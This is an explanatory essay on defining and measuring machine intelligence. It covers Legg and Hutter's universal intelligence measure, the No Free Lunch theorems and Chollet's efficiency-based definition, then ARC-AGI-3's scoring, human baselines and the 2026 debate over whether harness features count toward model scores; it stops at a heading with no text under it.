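In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. One of their examples is a game with two coins. In each round the agent guesses how many will land heads, sees how they land, and earns a reward if it guessed right. Always guessing one head wins half the rounds if the coins are fair. An agent that keeps count of the results will notice if the coins are biased and change its guess.

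An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every possible environment, added up with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action from the history so far. A person pressing buttons on a keyboard qualifies.
- μ is an environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
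- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ is the agent's score.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can print it. A long record of coin tosses almost always has high complexity, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the record. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its shortest program.

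Infinitely many environments cannot all count equally, so some weighting is necessary. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to express Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, so they already reward a preference for simplicity.

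Suppose only three environments exist. One gives a reward for pressing "up", one for alternating between "up" and "down", and one for winning at chess. The shortest programs that simulate them are 3, 4 and 10 bits long (real ones would be far longer). The specialist is a chess program that earns no reward in the other two environments, and the generalist is a simple learner that tries actions and repeats what worked.

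| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press "up" | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Alternate | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | | | 0.001 | 0.0875 |

The generalist scores 0.5/8 + 0.4/16 = 0.0875, about 90 times as much as the specialist. If all three environments counted equally, the specialist would score higher, 1 to 0.9, so the ranking depends on the weights as well as breadth.

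Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue below a learner that just keeps a table of which actions have earned reward. Their other comparisons show why agents with memory and planning score higher, although neither ability appears in the formula. A learner that ignores its own previous action can't discover that alternating between actions earns reward. One that considers only the next reward will sit at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, while one that looks two steps ahead will climb up for a larger one.

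AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, favours the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. The formula ignores how much computing an agent needs. Legg and Hutter defend this by imagining a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a person. They argue that nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. Chollet's alternative definition does centre on efficiency, but in learning rather than computing.

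### From definition to test

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every input. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a billion bits, but any string that a short program can print has low complexity. Universal intelligence is therefore exactly defined but cannot be computed.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity of any kind, although nobody can check for every regularity. If they instead defined randomness as passing some fixed set of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. This is a good defence of the definition, but any actual score has to come from an approximation, which involves choices that the definition avoids. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and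 Veness, 2011) attempts one such approximation.

Part of the idea had already worked in practice in the C-Test, which José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, developed in the late 1990s. Test-takers predict the next letter in sequences of known complexity. The test measures complexity with a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts running time, which makes it computable. The sequence a, d, g, j (next letter m) has complexity 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next letter g) has complexity 12. Legg and Hutter report that people's results on the test were intuitively reasonable. Their main criticism is that it requires only prediction, while success in the world also requires action.

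Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed an interactive version, meant to be a single test for people, animals, machines and even extraterrestrials, at any speed and level of ability. It was also meant to be an "anytime" test, which an examiner can stop at any moment for a rough score or continue for a better one. Sampling environments at random would waste most of the session, because in many of them nothing the agent does matters. They therefore accept only environments that respond quickly to the agent's actions, separate good agents from bad ones, and are balanced, meaning that rewards are not high or low regardless of skill. The test then adapts to the examinee's level, as computerised exams for people do. These restrictions make testing feasible, but the score no longer covers all computable environments.

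### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the programming language, which theorists call the reference machine. Chess is simple in a language that has a built-in command for it. Legg and Hutter point out that switching languages changes complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. They accept that a switch could change how agents rank, but expect the effect on highly intelligent agents to be minor as long as the language is simple.

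Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score enormously. Their argument can be illustrated with an environment that has a single decision, where going left brings the maximum reward forever and going right brings nothing. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight and divides the remaining 0.1% among all environments in their old proportions. Every agent that starts by going left then scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts by going right scores below 0.001, regardless of its other abilities. AIXI, built for the original reference machine, scores near the bottom if it goes right. A similar construction can bring any computable agent close to the maximum score, including one that does nothing, and Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective".

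The fixed number of bits offers little reassurance when the weights fall so steeply. Cutting all the other environments to a thousandth of their weight is equivalent to adding about ten bits to each one's description, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Those ten bits overturn the whole ranking, though they would hardly matter in measuring the complexity of a long text.

Nobody would choose such a language in practice, and Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring short translations to and from a standard language doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard. A broad learner would probably score higher than a chess program under any ordinary programming language. But when two agents each beat the other at many things, as people and current AI systems do, the choice of language could determine which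 one scores higher.

Another objection is that the measure gives most of its weight to environments nobody cares about. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, although almost all environments are more complex. The exact share depends on the reference machine, but 100 bits is only about twelve characters of text. An environment that small resembles the alternating game more than a kitchen or a law firm. Legg and Hutter answer that a very high score also requires reasonable performance in many complex environments, and that an agent that achieved it would be powerful and flexible. That is plausible at the top of the scale, but lower down, an agent could gain more from mastering toy games than from learning a profession. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe responded to the objection by giving complex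 environments more weight in their test.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether. But an agent needs some preference among possible worlds, because without one, no way of learning is better than any other.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

That result is the No Free Lunch theorem, which has several versions. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that any two search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Even when the goal is to find the highest point, an algorithm that always climbs does no better on average than one that always descends.

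The version for prediction is easier to prove. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) state it in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. If every function from a finite set of inputs to k possible values is equally likely, then any algorithm that sees the function's values at some inputs and guesses the rest will, on average, get a fraction (k − 1)/k of its guesses wrong.

With three inputs and the values 0 and 1, there are eight functions, from 000 to 111. The algorithm sees the first two values and predicts the third. Two possible rules are to repeat the last value and to reverse it:

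| Values seen | Functions that fit | "Repeat" is right for | "Reverse" is right for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000, 001 | 000 | 001 |
| 0, 1 | 010, 011 | 011 | 010 |
| 1, 0 | 100, 101 | 100 | 101 |
| 1, 1 | 110, 111 | 111 | 110 |

Exactly two functions fit each row, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. Over the four rows, every rule is right for four functions and wrong for four, an error rate of one half, as the theorem states. Random guessing has the same average error rate. The general proof uses the same counting argument with larger numbers.

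The theorem depends on all functions being equally likely. Lattimore and Hutter note that under this assumption a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. If constant functions are more likely, with 000 and 111 each having a probability of 30% and the other six functions sharing the remaining 40% equally, then "repeat" is right 73% of the time and "reverse" 27%. Legg and Hutter's weights are also unequal, so the theorem does not apply to universal intelligence.

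Unequal probabilities do not always make unseen values predictable. If 000, 001, 110 and 111 each have a probability of 25% and the rest never occur, the first two values always match, but the third is still a coin toss. The structure has to link what the learner has seen to what it has not. According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all search algorithms perform equally well on average across a set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling a problem's values among its inputs always gives another problem in the set. Real landscapes do not meet this condition, because neighbouring points have similar heights and shuffling them would make the terrain jagged, so climbing can beat descending on real hills. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the problems people care about in practice are unlikely to meet the condition either.

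Useful generality is possible if the world's problems share structure and a learner tends to look for it. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) notes that a preference for simple answers is enough for learning from simple data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) says it is absurd, in any real situation, to assume that structured and random data are equally likely. But the mathematical guarantees are weaker. Lattimore and Hutter proved that some algorithm beats chance when simpler problems are more likely, but they describe this result as extremely weak because the advantage could be tiny.

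It is also unclear what justifies the preference for simplicity. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that justifying it by its past success is circular. If every sequence of problems is equally likely, past problems reveal nothing about the next one. Appealing to evolution has the same problem. In their toy model, each creature is born with a fixed function and survives each day only if its function gives the right output. If the first generation is a uniform sample of all functions, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

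Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring short programs that can draw on all the information a learner already has. The words "text of Hamlet" are enough to retrieve the play only for someone who has memorised it or knows where to find a copy. They show that another method can beat this one only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. This gives a reason to choose one reference machine over another, but the choice depends on the learner, so it doesn't provide a neutral scale for comparing a person with a machine.

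One form of the no-free-lunch theorem holds even in a structured world. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) deals with results in which every learner fails at some task that another learner masters. For any computable predictor of 0s and 1s, there is a sequence in which every digit is the opposite of the one predicted. That sequence is computable, so another program could have it built in and predict it perfectly. No computable agent can therefore be good at everything, a fact also used to argue against calling people general. But a predictor may never encounter the sequence constructed to defeat it.

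### Generality relative to a distribution of tasks

If a claim of generality depends on which problems are likely, it seems reasonable to require anyone making the claim to say which problems they assume are likely. *The Relativity of AGI*, from January 2026, includes this requirement in its definition, under which a system is AGI only relative to a set of tasks, a probability for each task, a measure of performance and a budget of time, computing and other resources. The system must meet nine conditions, including breadth, learning within a task, transfer between tasks and knowing when it is likely to fail. To satisfy breadth, for example, it might have to succeed at 95% of tasks drawn at random.

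Suppose an assistant succeeds at 98% of office tasks and 60% of hospital tasks. If nine in ten of an employer's tasks are office tasks and the rest are hospital tasks, the assistant succeeds 94% of the time. If another employer's tasks are split evenly between the two, it succeeds 79% of the time. With a threshold of 90%, the same assistant counts as broad for the first employer but not for the second.

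The paper claims considerably more than this, and its proofs do not support all of it. To prove that generality is relative, it compares a distribution containing only one task, which the agent does well, with another containing only one task, which the agent does badly. Neither distribution tests breadth, so the proof does not show whether two realistic, varied sets of tasks would give different results.

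The paper also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make a system no longer count as AGI, but its proof only covers changes larger than the failure rate the definition tolerates. If the definition allows a 5% failure rate, an agent that fails 1% of the time will still meet the breadth condition after any shift of up to 4 percentage points. Another theorem, on robustness to altered tasks, works only if the definition tolerates no failures.

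The paper's most striking claim is that no computable procedure can decide, for every system, whether it is AGI. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no program can determine non-trivial facts about the behaviour of every possible program. But Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever, and the paper's definition limits each agent's time and computing. If the list of tasks is finite, a tester could in principle run the agent on each task until it reached that limit and count the successes. If the list is infinite and the probabilities are known, a tester could cover tasks that make up 99.9% of the probability and remain unsure about breadth only for agents very close to the threshold. Such testing might require far too much computation to carry out, but that is a practical obstacle rather than a theoretical one. The requirement to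 name the tasks and their probabilities does not depend on any of these theorems.

### Where people fall on the scale

Universal intelligence assigns people a score as it does any other agent, and the human score has no special status on the scale. Legg and Hutter expected a person to do well in extremely simple environments, where the pattern is easy to spot. They were unsure about more complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses. They wondered whether some machine learning algorithms might have more universal intelligence than a person, and said that only experiments could settle the question.

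The difference might show in an environment that rewards a fixed pattern of 60 left and right presses, repeated forever. A short program that recorded which presses were rewarded would play perfectly from the second round. A person without pen and paper would probably need many rounds to learn the pattern. Each such pattern has a tiny weight in the formula, but there are 2⁶⁰ of them, so their combined weight matters.

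AIXI has the highest possible score on this scale. Leike and Hutter proved that computable agents can get arbitrarily close to that score, for instance by storing a table of AIXI's early moves. So if a person scores below AIXI, some computable agent outscores them, although its table might be too large to build.

The size of the gap between a person's score and the maximum depends on the reference machine, which sets the language for describing environments. If a person's behaviour is computable, that person would score close to the maximum under some language, perhaps one in which faces, tools and conversations have very short descriptions. The same person could score much lower under a language that favoured long binary patterns.

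## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

Universal intelligence measures an agent's results, regardless of how it acquired its abilities. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought this left out the most important thing. A machine may do a task very well because its makers programmed the answers into it, or because it practised for the equivalent of thousands of years, and still fail at the next one. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and built a test based on that definition. The test's latest successor, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of unfamiliar games. The best AI scores on it rose from under 1% to 100% during 2026.

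### How developers can buy skill

Chollet argues that developers can reach any level of skill at a known task by using built-in knowledge or training data. Deep Blue's engineers used built-in knowledge. To illustrate the use of data, Chollet describes a program that stores situations from a video game with a good move for each. In a new situation, it looks up the most similar stored one. The program barely generalises, but with unlimited recorded play it could master any video game, because some stored situation would always be close enough. Adding more entries improves its play without making it better at learning something else.

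OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. The system also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

People tend to infer intelligence from skill because this works for other people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. The inference fails for a machine that acquired its skill in another way. Chollet uses this to explain the "AI effect", the complaint that critics stop calling an ability intelligent as soon as a machine has it. On this account, the critics are right about a chess program, because the intelligence was in the engineers who wrote it. Chollet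 compares the program to the paper on which someone has written a proof.

The argument is strongest against measuring intelligence by skill at one task, or at a few tasks the developers knew in advance. It is weaker against measuring it by skill at thousands of varied tasks, since nobody could collect enough data to fill a lookup table covering every job in an economy. A system that did all those jobs well would almost certainly have to generalise, though a list of its skills would not show how well it generalises.

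### The formula

In simplified form, a task contributes this much to a system's intelligence:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The system's intelligence is the average over all tasks in a stated scope, with each task multiplied by a value for how much it matters. Chollet defines the terms using Kolmogorov complexity:

- Skill is the average score that the system's finished program for the task would get in new situations.
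- Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system contains before training. If the shortest program that plays a game well is 1,000 bits long, and access to the untrained system would shorten it by 200 bits, the system's prior knowledge is 0.2.
- Experience is the relevant, new information that the system receives in training, also as a share of the solution. Irrelevant data do not count. Information that a slow learner needs to see ten times counts ten times.
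- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing after combining the untrained system with the shortest program that does perfectly in training. It is zero if the simplest rule that fits the training examples also works in the test.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that the point −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". The next point, −0.1, is true, so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that preparing for surprises takes a longer program. This is in some tension with the preference for simplicity in Legg and Hutter's measure, although a simple rule can be the best choice on average and still fail in the cases that require adaptation.

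Suppose two systems learn a new card game and both eventually win 80% of their games. Each starts with a fifth of the knowledge it needs. The quick learner picks up each remaining piece after seeing it once, while the slow learner needs many repetitions. The table, whose numbers are invented, adds a third system whose engineers programmed most of the strategy into it.

| System | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Prior knowledge | Experience | Result |
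|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Slow learner | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.10 |
| Pre-programmed system | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

The quick learner scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.40 and the slow learner scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 3.8) = 0.10, so the quick learner scores four times as high for the same skill. The pre-programmed system has the same total of prior knowledge and experience as the quick learner, but it scores lower because nine tenths of the solution was built in, which means its generalisation difficulty cannot be more than 0.1.

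As with universal intelligence, no program can compute these quantities exactly. Someone also has to choose the scope and the value of each task. Chollet means the formula to guide research and the design of tests, and does not present it as the one true definition. It leaves out how much computation, time and energy a system uses and how much risk it takes, though Chollet lists all four as possible additions.

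*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Under Chollet's definition, a surgeon with forty years of experience who has become slow to learn anything new has a great deal of skill but not much intelligence. That is a defensible use of the word, but many people would also count the surgeon's judgement as intelligence, however long it took to acquire.

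### Why Chollet still compares machines with people

Chollet wants to measure machines against human intelligence, even though his formula doesn't mention people and he regards human intelligence as highly specialised. The formula needs a scope, because no learner does better than the others across all possible problems. Chollet argues that the only scope researchers can currently define meaningfully is the set of tasks that matter to people. He adds that we would not recognise a system as intelligent if its abilities had no overlap with ours. He concludes that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary", and rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put every agent on one absolute scale.

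This is a practical reason for using people as the standard, and Chollet does not treat them as an upper limit. A machine could have a wider scope than people or learn more efficiently within the same scope.

A machine and a person can be compared fairly only if they can learn the same tasks, aim for the same level of skill and start with similar knowledge. Whichever needs less experience is then the more intelligent. Since nobody can measure prior knowledge exactly, Chollet proposes tests that require only Core Knowledge, a small set of assumptions that some developmental psychologists think infants are born with. It covers objects (they hold together and do not vanish), agents (they have goals), small numbers and simple geometry. A test built on it can't include words, arrows or chess.

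Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of "before" and "after" grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that the winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, and that the best result in the 2024 competition was 53.5%. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. That year's competition winner scored 24%, and the 2026 winner scored 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*.

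The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes that these results come partly from training on similar puzzles, whether or not developers intended this. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct code numbers for the colours in its reasoning, such as 3 for green, although its instructions didn't include them. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC data. The foundation also describes how a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the solutions, millions of times. With enough puzzles, little about the real test would still be new, and the model would be a more sophisticated version of Chollet's table.

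### Other definitions based on adaptation

Other researchers also define intelligence as adaptation but disagree about what a system must use sparingly. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Pei Wang defines it as adapting to an environment with too little knowledge and too few resources. An intelligent system must have finite computing power, respond in time, and accept tasks it was not prepared for. AIXI, which has the highest possible universal intelligence, would not qualify because its computing power is unlimited. Wang's definition explains why a mind needs shortcuts and guesses, but unlike Chollet's formula, it does not give a number for comparing two systems.

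Michael Timothy Bennett, in a 2025 overview of AGI research, likewise treats intelligence as adaptation and describes AGI as an "artificial scientist". Science demands a lot of adaptation because a scientist must decide which questions are worth asking and find experiments that could answer them. Bennett sees efficiency in using examples and energy as the current bottlenecks, but Chollet's formula includes only efficiency with examples. Using the artificial scientist as a threshold for AGI raises the same problem as other expert standards, since most people are not scientists.

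Goldfeder and colleagues define Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they reject his use of people as the benchmark. In their view, systems that improve by playing against themselves or exploring simulations can overtake people without imitating them, so a human benchmark could misdirect research.

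They also drop the word "general" because they consider people too specialised to deserve it, and because they think a system with limited resources does better by concentrating them. Training on several tasks at once can make a system worse at each if the tasks compete for its capacity, so they think separate AIs should handle tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry. Yet a system that can adapt to *any* human task needs at least as much breadth as people have. The two claims are compatible if one broad learner produces many specialists. Chollet makes this distinction explicitly, separating an intelligent system from the "skill programs" it generates for particular tasks. The learner would then still be general in the ordinary sense.

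Goldfeder and colleagues require non-human tasks to have utility, in order to exclude an endless supply of pointless ones, but they leave the term undefined. They mention economic value and societal agreement as candidates and say that their argument does not depend on the choice, but any actual measurement would. Suppose a system learns within a day to predict share prices from satellite images but needs a year to learn to identify whales by their calls. It would count as a faster learner if utility meant market value than if it meant whatever the public thinks worthwhile.

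Speed and efficiency can also conflict. Suppose one machine needs 20 photographs of leaves and a week of computing to learn to recognise a new crop disease, while another needs two million photographs and an hour. The second, being faster, does better on Goldfeder and colleagues' measure as they state it, although they also briefly mention efficiency under realistic constraints. The first does far better on Chollet's measure. A farmer with 20 photographs and a week to spare needs the first machine. Wang would add that a farmer who must decide by tonight needs a machine that can give a reasonable answer before it has finished learning.

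### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is the most direct attempt to turn Chollet's definition into a working test. The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as a system that can learn everything people can, with no more experience than they need. In ARC-AGI-3, test-takers have to find the information they need, which the older puzzles supplied in their examples.

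The test consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or, in some games, click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. In the game tu93, for example, the player has to find out by experiment that the screen shows a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

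The designers kept out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also wanted each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. They treated two games as probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation uses 55 others to test commercial models and reserves the remaining 55 for its annual competition.

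The score depends on how many actions the player needs, compared with people playing the game for the first time. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about software for playing such games, gives the formula from the official scoring program:

level score = (human actions ÷ machine actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If people need 10 actions, a machine that also needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. The designers squared the ratio of human to machine actions because otherwise a machine that needed twice as many actions as people would still get 50%. In practice, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, since finishing after that point would earn at most 4%.

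Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a machine that plays the first three levels as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15 = 40%. The overall score is the average over all games, not the percentage of games solved. A machine that finished every level but took twice as many actions as people would score only 25%.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model's reasoning between moves doesn't count, however long it takes. Like Chollet's definition, the score therefore measures how efficiently a model uses experience rather than computing. But the score covers only part of the denominator in Chollet's formula, because it doesn't include prior knowledge. The designers try to hold prior knowledge constant by making the games new to everyone. If a developer trained a model on large numbers of similar games,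 the model could score well because of that training rather than an ability to learn new skills efficiently, as Chollet warned. The foundation acknowledges this risk and tries to keep systems built specifically for the test off its official leaderboard.

### The human players and the revised baseline

The human results come from members of the public who played at a testing centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published in April 2026, reports 458 participants. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports 486, with 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The organisers did not select people for special ability and never mentioned AI testing to them. In each 90-minute session, a participant tried about nine games, once each. Participants received $115 to $140 for taking part, plus $5 for each game they finished.

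About ten people tried each game, and the designers considered a game for the final set only if at least two of them completed every level. When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve them all. In the published data for the 25 public games, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. The public games are easier than the private ones.

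The baseline for each level was the second-best human result until April 2026, when ARC Prize replaced it with the median among players who completed the level. In at least one game, players had to guess at an early choice, and a wrong guess ruled out the shortest solution, so a very tight baseline partly measured luck. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Under the old maximum, someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still have scored below 100% overall.

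Suppose five people finish a level in 12, 15, 20, 26 and 40 actions. The old baseline is 15 and the new one is 20. A machine that takes 30 actions would score (15 ÷ 30)² = 25% under the old baseline and (20 ÷ 30)² = 44% under the new one. ARC Prize put the overall effect at only half a percentage point, but it can be larger for a machine that completes most levels somewhat inefficiently.

The median leaves out everyone who failed the level, so matching it on every level is much harder than matching the average participant. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

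### Results in 2026

In March 2026 the leading models could hardly play. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

The standard harness is the same for every model. It carries forward the notes a model writes but not its private reasoning, the hidden working it produces before each reply. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses features from the model's developer. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and uses compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting off the oldest part.

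| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports the 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz gives the November scores on the standard harness in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Although GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score overall, Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead when both models use the standard harness.

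ARC Prize also compared Astra with people on each level. With its reasoning kept and its effort set to maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The test's designers found that a leading model tends either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as a person. This surprised them, because they had expected machines to need far more exploration than people even once they could solve the games.

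Astra's notes give some idea of how it does this. For each game, it invented a compact notation to record where objects were, what each control did and which steps came next. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms. This looks much more like working out rules than looking up stored moves. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, called it an advance and felt vindicated by the symbolic models of the games, but said the key question was how robust the ability is.

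Astra learned the games in few moves, but running it was expensive. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The human participants cost about $13 per game attempted, plus the $5 for each one they finished. Most of that paid for their time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity. If the definition of intelligence included energy use, as Bennett's emphasis suggests it should, people would still be far ahead.

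### Whether retained reasoning is part of the system's intelligence

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% started an argument about which number measures Astra's intelligence. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* favours the lower one because OpenAI sells a model, while the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system. It also criticises a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the scores come from different harnesses. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%.

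OpenAI had argued the opposite in July, after examining why Sol did so badly. The standard harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. It kept Sol's past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and runs them that way in its own products. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced a sixth as much output.

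OpenAI has the better argument when the aim is to compare systems with people. The human players in San Francisco kept their memories between moves. A person who forgot every plan after each move and had only a few brief notes to go on would also score badly, and the score would be a poor measure of how well that person normally learns. Chollet includes memory in his definition of intelligence. Retaining its reasoning gives a system no prior knowledge of a game and no extra experience of it, but does affect how much the system learns from the experience it has, which is what the definition is supposed to measure.

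A harness can also contain its designers' ideas about how to play, so a test may still need to restrict which harnesses it allows. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a harness that Duke University researchers built while working with three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game, but left it at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that specially engineered harnesses were not a useful way to measure progress towards AGI. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, contains general memory features and no strategies for the games.

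ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. Astra wrote maze solvers and programs that predicted the patrols' movements. The human players had no computer to program and no scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) presents a harder case, a competition system built from a freely available model with no internet access. The system tests guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The model doesn't change during a game, so whatever the system learns is in its files and in the text it is currently reading. If the files don't count as part of the system, no lasting part of it has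 learned anything. But Frieder also chose this procedure for the test, so some of the credit belongs to the designer, as with the Duke harness.

The harness matters a great deal, but it also took a better model than Sol to reach Astra's score of 99.9%. Sol had the same two kinds of help and reached only 38.3%, on easier games. The claim that Astra's high score came from the harness "and not the model" is therefore also too strong.

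Retained reasoning does not explain the whole gap either. When ARC Prize set Astra's reasoning effort to "none", the model scored 35.2% with the standard harness and 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. That setting should leave little private reasoning to keep, so much of the benefit may come from how the adapter preserves the rest of the history. ARC Prize did not publish separate results for the two features.

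The standard harness still has a use. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize defended it against OpenAI's criticism as a fair way to compare models, without settings that only one company provides. It also tests a useful ability, which is deciding what to write down before losing the rest. But identical conditions can favour some models over others. A model that learned in training to rely on its private reasoning loses more than one that habitually writes good notes, and this may account for part of Claude Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, clearly labelled.

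### Why ARC Prize does not call the result AGI

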